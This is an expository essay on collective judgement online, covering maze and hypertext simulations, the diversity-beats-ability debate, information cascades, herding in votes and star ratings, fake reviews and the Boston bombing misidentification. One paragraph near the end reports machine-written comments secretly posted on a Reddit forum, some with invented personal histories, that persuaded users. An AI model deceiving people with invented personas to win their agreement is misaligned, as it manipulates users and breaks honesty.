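Johnson's simulation tests how well a group's combined decision holds up when some of the information is lost or garbled. It uses a maze with 35 nodes, or junctions, and 14 equally short routes of nine steps from start to finish. A hundred agents explore the maze separately, using only the information available at each node.

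Every agent goes through the maze twice. In the learning phase, it tries links it has not used before and gives the link it chooses at each node a higher preference than the alternatives, until it happens to reach the exit. In the application phase, it follows its strongest preference at each node, which removes many of the loops from its route. Johnson found the collective's route by averaging the agents' preferences at every node and applying the same rules to the averages.

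| Method | Steps to the exit |
|---|---|
| Random walk | 138 on average |
| Single agent, learning | 34.3 on average |
| Single agent, applying what it learned | 12.8 on average |
| Collective of more than 20 agents | 9 to 11 |
| Collective led by a random agent at each node | about 45 |

The collective did better than the average agent once it had more than five members. It also did better on other mazes, including more complex ones, although the number of agents it needed varied.

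Combining routes can help because different agents know different parts of the maze. Suppose one agent reaches a certain junction in two steps, then takes seven more to reach the exit. Another takes six steps to reach the same junction but only three from there to the exit. Both routes are nine steps long, but the first agent's path to the junction and the second agent's path from it make a route of five. Joining the other two parts would give a route of 13, so the method depends on the averages favouring the better choice at most junctions, as they generally did in Johnson's mazes.

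It took about 45 steps when a different, randomly chosen agent decided at each node. Adding more agents to the pool did not help. Johnson and colleagues take this as a warning about changing the dominant individual in the middle of a task. This is weak evidence against leadership itself, because following a single agent all the way would take 12.8 steps on average. An agent's preferences make sense as a sequence, so someone who follows a piece of each agent's sequence can easily go round in circles.

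#### Noise, weaker performers and unskilled agents

Moderate errors did surprisingly little damage. Johnson modelled miscommunication by randomly replacing some of the collective's preferences with a small value. The collective became worse than the average agent only when this happened about half the time or more. Most other ways of degrading the agents' contributions either had no effect or increased the number of members the collective needed to find a shortest route.

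Johnson and colleagues conclude that more people can contribute to a decision when a network reduces noise and loss. But a collective that tolerates so much noise does not depend heavily on perfect transmission. The simulation gives at least as much support to another advantage of the internet, its ability to recruit enough contributors to make up for the errors.

Leaving out the weaker performers made the collective's route worse. This seems to contradict Mannes and colleagues' finding that a few judges with good records can match or beat the whole crowd. But Johnson's agents all followed identical rules, so those with short routes were luckier in their exploration, not more skilful. Removing the unlucky agents discarded information about parts of the maze without making the group more skilful. So the result doesn't show that an online community should keep members who are persistently bad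 at a task.

Some skill is still necessary. *The Science of Diversity and Its Relevance in a Fast Changing World*, a later account of the research, reports that the collective did no better than the average agent when the agents gathered their experience at random. It measures diversity by how much of each agent's information the others lack. Collectives that scored highly on this measure performed better and coped better with false information, because they still had information they could use when a wrong turn took them off the usual path. The breadth of the collective's experience did not predict its performance.

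The collective also adapted better to change. When the goal moved after the learning phase, the collective's route was about half as long as the average agent's.

#### What the maze leaves out

The collective's nine-step route is less impressive compared with the best agents' routes than with the average agent's. No route is shorter than nine steps, so the collective could at most tie with an agent that had found a shortest route by itself. Some of the hundred agents probably came close, since they averaged 12.8 steps with a standard deviation of 3.1. The best agent is also easy to identify by counting steps, so anyone with twenty recorded routes could pick the shortest. That route would be a much harder standard for the averaged preferences to beat.

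Most of the improvement also came before any pooling. An agent that remembered its first trip cut its journey from 34.3 steps to 12.8, and pooling then removed about three more steps.

The simulation involves no people. Its agents learn alone, without responding to one another's traces, and the researcher combines the results afterwards, so the procedure is more like Galton collecting cards at Plymouth than ants on a bridge. In a later version, agents could use each other's experience while learning, and individual agents improved. But when they relied on it too strongly, they all ended up with the same experience, and the collective became much more vulnerable to errors.

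### A hypertext that learned from its readers

The paper's other demonstration used people, and they followed each other's traces. In 1995 Bollen and Heylighen put a network of the 150 most frequent English nouns on the web. A visitor saw one noun as a heading with ten others below it, chose the most closely related one and moved to that noun's page, which had its own list of ten. Anyone who saw nothing suitable could ask for ten more. Under the instructions, still available in Principia Cybernetica's *The Adaptive Hypertext Experiment*, visitors were to choose sensible associations, such as "cat" or "bark" for "dog", and not private ones that only they would understand.

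Every possible link between two nouns had a weight, and the page listed the links with the largest weights first. The weights began as small random numbers, so the first lists were meaningless. Bollen and Heylighen, in *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models*, describe three rules that changed the weights as people browsed:

- Frequency: a link gains 1 each time someone uses it.
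- Transitivity: if someone goes from a first noun to a second and then to a third, the direct link from the first to the third gains 0.5.
- Symmetry: when someone uses a link, the link in the opposite direction gains 0.3. This rule applied only in the second of the two runs.

In the second run, a visitor who went from "mind" to "thought" to "idea" would add 1 to each of the two links used, 0.5 to the link from "mind" to "idea", and 0.3 to each of the two return links. The next visitor to "mind" might then find "idea" on the list, even though nobody had yet chosen it from that page.

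The lists improved quickly. At the start of the second run, the top five links from "mind" were "table", "order", "figure", "party" and "question". After 600 selections across the network, "thought", "idea" and "research" were at the top, though "light" and "law" were still on the list. After 4,200 selections, the top five were "thought", "idea", "knowledge", "view" and "education".

Bollen and Heylighen estimate that about 600 people took part in each run. They divided the number of requests to the server by the ten or so selections that people typically made. The first run received about 4,600 requests, so by this method it may have had closer to 460 participants.

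#### The attractor effect

Some nouns had many links leading to them, either by accident or because they were associated with many other words. These nouns drew more visitors, whose choices then strengthened the links. Bollen and Heylighen call this the "attractor effect". In the first run, almost every path ended in a cluster of closely connected nouns, such as "knowledge", "idea" and "theory". Few visitors reached nouns outside the cluster except by starting there at random, so the lists for those nouns remained poor.

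People tended to choose words near the top of a list, which kept those words near the top, much as happened on the ants' bridge. The 150 nouns received 4,200 selections in total, an average of only 28 each, and the attractor left many with far fewer.

The symmetry rule weakened the effect in the second run, because each step into the cluster also strengthened a path out of it. The network then formed several groups of related nouns, which Bollen and Heylighen gave names such as "time", "space" and "society". The "cognition" group still contained about a third of the grouped nouns.

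The rules could also introduce links that positive feedback alone would have kept hidden. In *Dynamic and adaptive structuring of the World Wide Web*, Bollen and Heylighen found that at least six of the 20 strongest links in the second run, including the one between "knowledge" and "research", received their first reward from transitivity or symmetry. Visitors began to choose them only later.

#### What the network measured

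After 4,200 selections, the weights in the two networks had a correlation of 0.58. That is substantial agreement for networks that started from different random lists and learned from different visitors, but the weights in one network accounted for only about a third of the variation in the other (0.58 squared is 0.34). Allowing for the missing symmetry rule in the first run raised the correlation to 0.63.

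Part of the disagreement probably came from chance early in each run rather than from differences between the visitors. Bollen and Heylighen also had a program with fixed associations browse and train 20 new networks, and the correlation between those networks averaged only 0.79. The networks' correlation with the program's own associations was 0.82. These two higher figures show how well the rules can work with a perfectly consistent user, but they are not evidence about people, whose associations the researchers had not measured separately.

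Johnson and colleagues describe the ordered lists as "useful collective knowledge". The lists record which words a group of people associate, which could help someone design a website or a thesaurus. But these associations can reflect shared mistakes. Most people who misplace Pennsylvania's capital would link "Philadelphia" to "capital", and a network trained on their clicks would put that link near the top. The experiment also did not test whether the lists helped anyone find information faster.

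A stable list is not necessarily a good one. The rules had no equivalent of evaporation, and the rewards stayed the same size while the weights grew, so each new click made less and less difference. If a link had built up 100 points early on, a rival would need 101 later selections to overtake it.

Bollen and Heylighen consider the objection that ranking links by use would merely strengthen "conventional wisdom" and stifle unpopular associations. They reply that an author's own links would remain in the document, so anyone could still link to unorthodox work. They add that a link competes only with others from the same page. Visitors to a specialised or controversial page are likely to know the subject, and as a group they may know relevant documents that the author does not.

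This is a good answer for a specialist page that attracts specialists, but it is less convincing for a page with a mixed audience, where the majority decides which links are easy to find. In the experiment, visitors also drifted from all over the network towards the same few general words, though they had been asked to associate freely and were not looking for anything in particular.

### Can a diverse group beat the ablest?

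The maze result, in which weaker performers improved the collective's route, resembles a far more famous claim, which Scott Page sums up as "diversity trumps ability". In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Page report that a team picked at random from a diverse pool of intelligent problem solvers does better than a team of the pool's best performers.

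Diversity here means differences in how people represent a problem and search for answers. DeGroat's *Diverse groups find better solutions to problems, U-M researcher says* retells Page's example of the ice-cream makers Ben and Jerry, who arranged test pints by the number and size of the chunks. They moved from pint to pint, tasting as they went, until no neighbouring pint was better. A consultant who arranged the same pints by calories would have different neighbouring pints to try. That arrangement might be worse in general, but it could still lead from Ben and Jerry's favourite to something tastier.

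In Hong and Page's model, group members take turns, each starting from the best answer the previous one found. Shalizi points out in *The Logic of Diversity* that this is quite different from averaging independent guesses, because each guess depends heavily on the one before. The dependence does no harm in the model, since members accept a change only if it improves the answer. It also makes the model a closer match than Galton's competition for communities where people build on what earlier users left behind.

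#### The simulation

Hong and Page's simulation arranges 2,000 possible answers in a ring and gives each a random value. Every solver has three step sizes, such as four, 12 and five. A solver checks the answer four places ahead and moves there if its value is higher, then tries 12 places, then five, and then four again. It stops when none of its steps leads to a higher value, and the next member of the group takes over. The group stops when all its members are stuck at the same answer.

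Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, reproduced the result with groups of nine, step sizes from 1 to 12 and values from 1 to 100. Over 1,000 runs, the random groups' answers had an average value of 94.82 and the best performers' answers 92.53. The random group won 97.6 per cent of the time. The best performers tended to have the same few step sizes, so they got stuck in the same places.

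But the "best" solvers on one ring had mostly been lucky, like the agents with short routes through Johnson's maze. Real expertise should carry over from one problem to another of the same kind, yet when Grim and colleagues tested the same solvers on a second random ring, the correlation between their two sets of scores was only 0.16.

To allow for expertise, Grim and colleagues smoothed the rings so that neighbouring answers had similar values. Even slight smoothing raised the correlation to 0.89. Once the randomly assigned values were more than about four places apart on average, groups of the best performers began to do slightly better than the random groups. Random groups did better again when solvers had a wider range of step sizes. When all members searched at once and then restarted from the best answer found, groups that mixed experts with random solvers did better than groups of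 either kind alone.

In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) found a simpler reason why random groups did well in the original simulation. In nearly half the cases, a random group of ten had all twelve possible step sizes among its members, so it could search exhaustively. They also tested an earlier Hong and Page model, in which answers are strings of zeros and ones and solvers flip particular digits. Neither random nor high-ability groups did systematically better in that model when the starting point and the order of the solvers' moves varied. They still think diversity may often beat ability, but conclude that these models cannot show when it does.

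#### The theorem

Hong and Page supported the simulation with a theorem. A small example adapted from *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* shows how it works. Four answers, A to D, have values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the table shows where each of three solvers goes from each answer.

| Starting answer | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.25) | B | A | B |
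| B (0.5) | B | C | B |
| C (0.75) | D | C | C |
| D (1) | D | D | D |
| Average value reached | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Solver 1 is the best on average but gets stuck at B. Fifty copies of Solver 1 get stuck there too, because each makes the same moves. If Solver 2 joins, the pair can go from A to B, then to C and D, and they reach the best answer from any starting point.

The theorem generalises this. It assumes that solvers never make an answer worse, that no solver always finds the best answer, that one solver is better on average than any other, and that for every answer except the best, at least one solver will move to a different one. It compares a large random group with an equally large group of top performers, both drawn from a pool containing many copies of each solver.

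The mathematician Abigail Thompson objects that the conclusion is little more than a restatement of these assumptions. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, she gives the example of six solvers, one of whom is picked by each throw of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick every solver at least once, so that group always finds the best answer. Among 10,000 throws, the best fifty will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver, who sometimes fails. The "diverse" group does better because it contains the best solver and all the others.

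Thompson also found that the theorem was false as originally stated. If two answers have the same value, a solver may move from one to the other without improving anything, and the whole group can get stuck. Requiring every answer to have a different value fixes the proof. But the theorem still does not apply to hiring, because employers cannot choose from thousands of copies of each applicant. People can also divide up a task such as painting a house, while ten copies of an algorithm would all paint the same wall.

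*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* adds that the assumptions imply a much stronger result than Hong and Page claimed. A large enough random group would beat the experts and also unanimously reach the perfect answer every time. Few online communities behave like that, which is a good reason to doubt that the assumptions describe them.

Defenders have had more success in answering Thompson's criticism of the simulation. Thompson found that groups chosen for maximum diversity did worse than the median random group, and concluded that the benefit came from randomness. Grim and colleagues found that their maximally diverse groups consistently beat random ones. The two results are compatible because the researchers measured diversity differently. Thompson used Hong and Page's own measure, which compares step sizes position by position, so solvers with steps of (1,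 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different even though they can make the same jumps. Grim and colleagues avoided repeating step sizes within a group, which gave the group more places to look. The explanation that best fits both findings is that a group does well when its members can try many different moves.

#### Relays of real people

In *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020) ran experiments comparing people who built on a predecessor's solution with people who worked alone and had the best of their solutions selected afterwards. Which method did better depended on an aspect of the solvers' skill and on the complexity of the problem.

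Relays also require people to recognise an improvement. Solvers in Hong and Page's model always agree on which of two answers is better, which is realistic for a computer program that either runs or crashes, but much less so for a policy proposal or a disputed paragraph. *The more the merrier?*, a study of group decisions, found that large groups might not be preferable for complex problems whose correct answers are hard to demonstrate. Shalizi adds that people who think differently often want different things, so the diversity that helps a group search for solutions may also stop it from agreeing on a goal.

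### What later recommendation systems confirmed

The growth of recommendation systems confirmed the 1998 paper's most specific prediction, that records of individual choices would become useful to other people. Google's original ranking method, published the same year, treated a link to a page as an endorsement and gave more weight to links from pages that were well linked. Collaborative filtering, which recommends items that people with similar preferences liked, became standard in online shops. In 2009 Netflix paid $1 million to a team whose program predicted customers' film ratings with about 10 per cent less error than the company's own system. The team used a large collection of other ratings that people had given deliberately, so the contest tested pooling preferences more directly than using passive traces.

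These systems predict what people will choose or enjoy. Their success does not show that the choices are well informed, and it falls far short of the larger hope expressed in the paper that networks would solve problems beyond anyone's understanding.

Later research also confirmed that the traces users leave depend partly on how a site displays its content. In 2005 Thorsten Joachims and colleagues at Cornell secretly swapped the top two results of a search engine for some participants. People still clicked the first result more often than the second, even when the second was more relevant. A site that treats those clicks as independent votes will overrate whatever it already ranks highly, and the same feedback affects rankings based on votes.

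Bollen and Heylighen also foresaw that a promising link on the real web may lead to a worthless page, a problem that could not arise in their experiment because the nouns had no content behind them. They suggested adding some form of "quality control". YouTube ran into this problem with videos whose titles and pictures attracted clicks that the contents did not deserve. In 2012 it began giving more weight to how long people watched. Viewing time is harder to increase with a misleading title than clicks are, but it measures interest rather than accuracy, and a gripping video can hold people's attention even if it is false.

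Search engineers can reduce the bias towards top results by occasionally shuffling the order and measuring how much position alone affects clicks. Shuffling also gives overlooked items a chance, which the short branch never really had because it opened late. Wu (2024), in *Better than best*, found a related benefit in simulations of group problem solving. Groups whose members switched to a randomly chosen solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one available.

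## Public votes and star ratings

An upvote or a four-star rating is a deliberate judgement, unlike a click. On most sites, though, people see earlier visitors' judgements before adding their own, which then affect what later visitors see.

On Reddit, where people submit links and comment on them, a post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. A higher score moves the post up the page, where more people see it and can vote on it. This is the same positive feedback that produced the attractor effect in Bollen and Heylighen's network of nouns. It can also keep comments from being seen, because Reddit shows only the top 200 comments on a post by default, and popular posts often receive thousands (Glenski and Weninger, 2016, *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*).

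Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, also sorts answers by votes by default. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) separates three possible influences on voters there: an answer's score, its position on the page, and its author's reputation, which comes from votes on earlier contributions. The effects of score and position are hard to tell apart because the two change together.

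On a shopping site, purchases are also part of the feedback loop between existing ratings and new ones. A product with a high average rating sells more, so more people can review it, and they often do so on a page that shows the average.

### Information cascades

An information cascade is a run of identical choices in which people follow earlier choices and ignore their own information. Suppose people choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B, which are equally likely to be better. Each person has a private tip that is right two times in three, and can see earlier people's choices but not their tips. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own tip.

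The first person follows their tip. The second person also follows their own, because it either agrees with the first person's tip or cancels it out. Others can therefore infer both tips from the two choices. Once the first two people have chosen A, the third has two tips in favour of A and at most one against, and chooses A whatever their own tip is. The fourth person learns nothing new from that choice, so they also choose A regardless of their tip, as does everybody after them.

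The first two tips are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they disagree, and the third person is in the same position as the first. A correct cascade is therefore four times as likely as a wrong one, so the crowd settles on the worse restaurant one time in five. By the time ten people have chosen, a cascade has begun in more than 98 per cent of cases, and once it has begun, later customers add no information. If 101 people had voted without seeing each other's choices, the majority would have been wrong about three times in 10,000.

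Joining the cascade is sensible for the individual, who is then right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for someone who relies on a tip alone. But it harms later people, who never learn what that person's tip was.

The one-in-five figure depends on how people settle ties. If they toss a coin instead of following their own tip, the formula in *Logical gaps in the approximate solutions of the social learning game* (2013) implies a wrong cascade two times in seven. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) proves that the crowd avoids wrong cascades if people occasionally act only on their own tip, even if they do so less and less often. In the best policy, the chance of doing so is inversely proportional to a person's place in the queue, so the thousandth person is a tenth as likely to ignore the crowd as the hundredth.

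Real people are more independent than the theory assumes. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) re-examined an experiment by Goeree and co-workers in which people drew coloured balls and guessed which of two urns they came from. When about 90 per cent of earlier guesses were wrong, only 77 per cent of the next guesses were. People gave others' guesses less weight than was best for them individually, but this kept the wrong answer from sustaining itself.

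### Eight versions of one music market

Nobody can normally rerun history to check whether a hit song would become a hit again. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts made this check possible by running the same market several times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

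Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others each belonged to one of eight "worlds", which all began with no downloads, and also saw how often people in their own world had downloaded each song. In the first of two experiments, the site arranged the songs randomly in a grid. In the second, it listed them from most to least downloaded for people who could see the counts.

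In every world, popular songs took a larger share of downloads than they did among people choosing independently. Which songs were popular also varied between worlds, and both effects were stronger when the site ranked the songs. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among independent listeners. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any level of success.

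Salganik and Watts then deceived participants by reversing the popularity chart, so that the most popular song appeared with the count and rank of the least popular, and so on through the list. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports that among 12,207 participants, false popularity became real over time for most songs. The best song was harder to suppress. According to van de Rijt, it beat the worst song among the later participants by 99 downloads to 58 in one world and by 75 to 74 in the other.

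Van de Rijt argues that such errors usually correct themselves, and that a false lead lasts only if newcomers choose the inferior option at least as often as earlier people did. Suppose 15 per cent of people would naturally prefer the inferior option, but 95 per cent of the first group happened to choose it. If the next group is the same size and gives equal weight to its own taste and the first group's choices, 55 per cent of it will choose that option. The overall share then falls to 75 per cent, so the group after that feels less pressure to follow.

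He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared the songs' ranking in each half with their ranking among independent listeners. The averages below, across the eight worlds, come from his figures. The benchmark is the correlation for similarly sized samples of independent listeners, which shows how high the correlations could be expected to go.

| Layout | First half | Second half | Benchmark, second half |
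|---|---|---|---|
| Songs in random positions | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Songs ranked by downloads | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The correction was almost complete when positions were random. It was slower in the ranked list, the layout closest to a real website, and one of the eight ranked worlds moved in the wrong direction. Van de Rijt also ran a longer online experiment with seven pairs of pictures, songs and texts. In every trial, the option that independent people preferred eventually took a stable lead, despite a false start.

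These results are encouraging, but van de Rijt limits the argument to situations where people can still easily find the unpopular options, which excludes a comment that has dropped out of Reddit's top 200. Self-correction also only restores the opinion most people would have held independently, including any bias they share, so it doesn't bring the crowd closer to the truth than its members would have been alone.

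### One random vote

Between December 2010 and May 2011, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested how much a single vote matters, using 101,281 comments on a live news site. They have never named the site, though Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* notes that they illustrated it with screenshots of Reddit. They gave some new comments one upvote or one downvote and left others alone. They assigned these votes at random, so any later difference between the groups came from the vote and not from the quality of the comments.

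According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the next person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32 per cent more likely to upvote it, and the final scores of these comments were 25 per cent higher on average. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings*, Aral adds that they were 30 per cent more likely to reach a score of 10. The average score on the site was 1.9, so a 25 per cent increase amounts to about half a vote. The greater chance of a very high score probably matters more, because high-scoring comments are the ones most people read.

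A false downvote also attracted more downvotes, but it attracted even more upvotes from people who apparently thought it unfair, and the comment's score ended up about where it would have been anyway. False upvotes were not corrected in this way. *Social Influence Bias* (Taylor 2013, in *Science*) attributes the higher scores partly to people changing their opinions. The false upvote brought out more voters, but there was little sign that it drew people who were more inclined to vote favourably. It raised scores in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, technology or general news.

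Glenski and Weninger repeated the experiment on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014, using 93,019 posts and a separate sample of comments (their paper reports both 96,486 and 128,316 comments). They subtracted their own vote from each final score before comparing the scores.

| Random first vote | Comments, Muchnik and co-workers | Posts on Reddit | Comments on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
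| Upvote | +25% | +11% | No clear change |
| Downvote | No overall change | −5% | −37% |

Reddit's ranking may explain why downvotes did so much more harm there. The site in the earlier experiment did not order comments by score, so people could still see a comment with a false downvote and upvote it. On Reddit, one downvote may be enough to hide a new comment in a busy thread. A random upvote also made a post 24.6 per cent more likely to reach a score of 2,000. But half of all posts finished with a score of 2 or less, so the averages depend heavily on a few big successes. Among the 500 most active sections of the site, the upvote had a statistically significant effect in only 22 per cent.

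#### How long the influence lasts

Two beer-rating websites provided a natural version of the experiment, because chance sometimes gave the same beer a very high first rating on one site and a very low one on the other. *When Sheep Shop* (2018) found that the next five ratings were about half a standard deviation higher on the site where the first had been high. The difference lasted until the beer had 20 or more reviews. A low first rating may therefore permanently lower the scores of the many beers that get few reviews.

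People are probably harder to sway when they can learn about an item elsewhere. *Culling the herd* (2016) tentatively suggests this is why customers of a video-on-demand service herded less in its experiments than people did in earlier studies. People can learn about a film from its trailer, critics and famous actors, but they can judge an anonymous comment only by its text and score.

Whether a long-run average recovers also depends on who is easily influenced. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, assume that someone who would privately give a rating *r*, but sees an average of *x*, will post

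λ*x* + (1 − λ)*r*

where λ is the weight that person puts on the average. If λ is unrelated to people's private opinions, the average eventually reaches the figure that independent raters would have produced. If the two are correlated, it settles at

μ − Cov(λ, *r*) / (1 − E[λ])

where μ is the independent average, Cov is the covariance and E[λ] is the average weight. Suppose half of a hotel's guests would give it five stars and half would give it three, so that μ is 4. The enthusiasts ignore the displayed average, but the others are polite and move halfway towards it. The average then settles at 4.33 and stays there, however many guests leave ratings. When Kontalexi and colleagues simulated strongly divided opinions among people who discounted averages far from their own view, the same item could settle at either of two widely separated ratings, depending on who rated it first.

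### Star ratings against expert tests

A displayed average rating could be a poor guide to quality even if it perfectly reflected independent opinions. In *Navigating by the stars*, de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016) compared Amazon's user ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories with scores from Consumer Reports, which tests products in laboratories. The categories included car seats, bike helmets, smoke alarms and blood pressure monitors.

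User ratings and test scores were only weakly related. The product with the higher user rating performed better in the tests only 57 per cent of the time, de Langhe says in University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers' trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study*. A coin toss would be right 50 per cent of the time. Even when the average ratings differed by more than a full star, the figure rose only to about 65 per cent, according to The Conversation's *How to split the good from the bad in online reviews*. User ratings also did not predict second-hand prices, though reliable products should hold their value better.

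Shoppers still relied on the average rating more than on price or the number of ratings, and trusted it about as much when it came from a few people as when it came from many. Köcher and Köcher (2018), in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*, repeated the comparison with Consumer Reports scores and again found a poor correlation.

Three replies appeared alongside the original study. Itamar Simonson questioned whether objective performance matters to buyers. In *Imperfect Progress*, he argued that reviews often greatly improve people's estimates of quality, while only a small minority consult Consumer Reports. Russell Winer and Peter Fader found the results neither insightful nor important. Robert Kozinets objected that the results cover a narrow part of what consumers experience. De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016) responded in *Star wars*, accepting Kozinets's point but rejecting the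 other criticisms.

Simonson has the better case for products that people buy for comfort, looks or taste, because users are the authority on those qualities. For safety equipment, laboratory tests are clearly the better reference. Most owners of a smoke alarm never have a fire, so they rate how easy it was to install and how often cooking set it off. Averaging thousands of these ratings gives a precise measure of convenience, but not of how well the alarm detects fires.

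Price also makes ratings harder to interpret. De Langhe and colleagues found that expensive products and premium brands received higher ratings than their test scores would justify. Yet in six experiments described in University of Colorado Boulder's *You're probably misreading online reviews. Here's why* (2025), people judged more expensive goods more harshly because they expected more for their money, and shoppers who read the ratings failed to allow for this. The findings may be compatible, because a high price on Amazon often comes with a prestigious brand and with features that the tests may not measure, and these could outweigh the stricter standard. Shoppers cannot separate the two influences by looking at a star rating.

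### Who leaves a review

Very few people contribute to these scores. The Conversation reports that only 1.5 per cent of buyers at one large retailer left a review. In *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015) estimate, without having measured it directly, that about 0.25 per cent of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view.

Star ratings can mislead because buyers with strong feelings are more likely to post reviews. A random sample of buyers would do little harm, even if it were small. Suppose 10,000 people buy a kettle, and 2,000 would give it five stars, 7,000 three and 1,000 one. The average across all buyers would be 3.2. If 4 per cent of the five-star group, 0.5 per cent of the three-star group and 3 per cent of the one-star group post reviews, the site will show 145 reviews with an average of 3.7. With more buyers and the same review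 rates, the site would show more reviews but about the same average.

Ratings on Amazon tend to be lopsided, with many fives, some ones and relatively few in between. When Nan Hu, Paul Pavlou and Jennifer Zhang asked 66 students to rate a randomly chosen music CD, the ratings roughly formed a bell curve, whereas the same CD's ratings on Amazon were mostly fives. They concluded that people who buy a CD are already inclined to like it. Aral pointed out that the students, unlike Amazon's reviewers, could not see earlier ratings, so herding might also explain some of the gap.

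### Votes on Stack Exchange answers

Voting should work better for answers to technical questions than for products such as kettles, because many readers can try a solution and see whether it works. But trying it takes effort, and voters often seem to use shortcuts. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) analysed five years of activity on 250 Stack Exchange communities. Users tended to favour answers that were higher on the page or longer relative to the others, especially when there were many to choose from. Askers relied on these cues more than voters did, so the green tick they give to an "accepted" answer may be a worse sign of quality than the answer's score.

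An answer's position on Stack Exchange seems to account for much of its popularity. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) reports an experiment in which paid workers chose among answers shown in an arbitrary order. The relationship between an answer's position and its chance of being chosen was very similar to the one on Stack Exchange, where votes had supposedly sorted the answers by quality. If position mattered only because better answers rise, the arbitrary order should have removed this relationship.

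In 2018 Tianyi Zhang and co-workers used software to examine 217,818 posts on Stack Overflow, the network's programming site. About 31 per cent contained code that potentially misused a programming interface in ways that could cause crashes or other faults, and posts with many votes were not necessarily more reliable. Users upvote code that works on the first try, even if it later fails under unusual conditions.

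### Fake reviews

Sellers have a reason to post fake reviews. In the best-known estimate of how common this is, Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas classed about 16 per cent of restaurant reviews on Yelp as suspicious because Yelp's own filter had set them aside. The filter presumably catches some honest reviews and misses some skilful fakes, so the true share of fakes could be higher or lower.

Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier studied fake hotel reviews without having to identify individual ones. They compared TripAdvisor, where anyone could review a hotel, with Expedia, where only people who had booked through the site could. Independent hotels gain more than chains from good reviews and risk less if caught faking them. Relative to Expedia, TripAdvisor had a larger share of five-star reviews for independent hotels than for chain hotels. Differences between the two sites' honest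 users would affect both kinds of hotel, so fake reviews are the most likely explanation for the gap.

Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio found Amazon sellers recruiting reviewers in private Facebook groups and tracked about 1,500 of the sellers' products. Ratings and sales rose while the sellers were buying reviews. After they stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, as real customers discovered the products' poor quality. Hollenbeck told Nautilus that the text of a review is little help in spotting fakes, because the writers have a strong incentive to sound authentic, and that a cluster of one-star complaints about quality is a better warning sign. Many customers have already bought the product by the time those complaints appear.

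Deleting a fake rating does not remove all its influence. As Aral points out, the honest ratings that people posted after seeing it remain on the page.

Language models have made convincing text very easy to produce. In a 2025 study by Weiyao Meng and co-workers, people trying to tell real product reviews from machine-written ones were right 50.8 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing. In the same year Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software and so has a commercial interest in the problem, examined about 30,000 Amazon reviews and classed about 3 per cent as AI-written. Of those, 74 per cent gave five stars, compared with 59 per cent of the others. Some of the reviews it classed as AI-written may be from real customers who had help with their wording.

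Machine-written comments can also win voters' approval. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 of them on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users award a mark to anyone who changes their mind. A draft paper that became public in 2025 reported that the comments earned these marks several times as often as people's comments did. Some accounts had invented personal histories, including one of a trauma counsellor, so users were rewarding persuasion that rested partly on lies. The researchers dropped their plan to publish after the forum's moderators protested.

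Stack Overflow banned AI-generated answers in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release. Its moderators explained that the answers were often wrong but typically looked good and were very easy to produce. This was a problem for a site that depends on volunteers to read and vote on answers. Today's systems make far fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are harder for a casual voter to notice.

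### The search for the Boston bombers

On 15 April 2013 two bombs killed three people near the finish line of the Boston Marathon. Reddit users set up a forum, r/findbostonbombers, to look for the bombers in photographs of the crowd. They circled men who carried large bags or seemed to be looking the wrong way, and upvotes brought the most striking images to the top. On 18 April the *New York Post* printed a picture of two men whom internet users had already singled out. Both were innocent, and one was a 17-year-old who had come to watch the race.

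That evening the FBI released pictures of its two real suspects. *The Washington Post* later reported that the FBI did this partly to protect people whom the media and internet users had wrongly accused. But Reddit users decided that one suspect looked like Sunil Tripathi, a Brown University student who had been missing for a month. Overnight, people on Twitter claimed that police had named him over their radio, and thousands repeated this as proof that Reddit had been right. Journalists later checked recordings of the radio traffic and found no mention of him. By morning the police had identified the bombers as Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. Tripathi, who had nothing to do with the attack, was already dead, and Reddit publicly apologised to his family.

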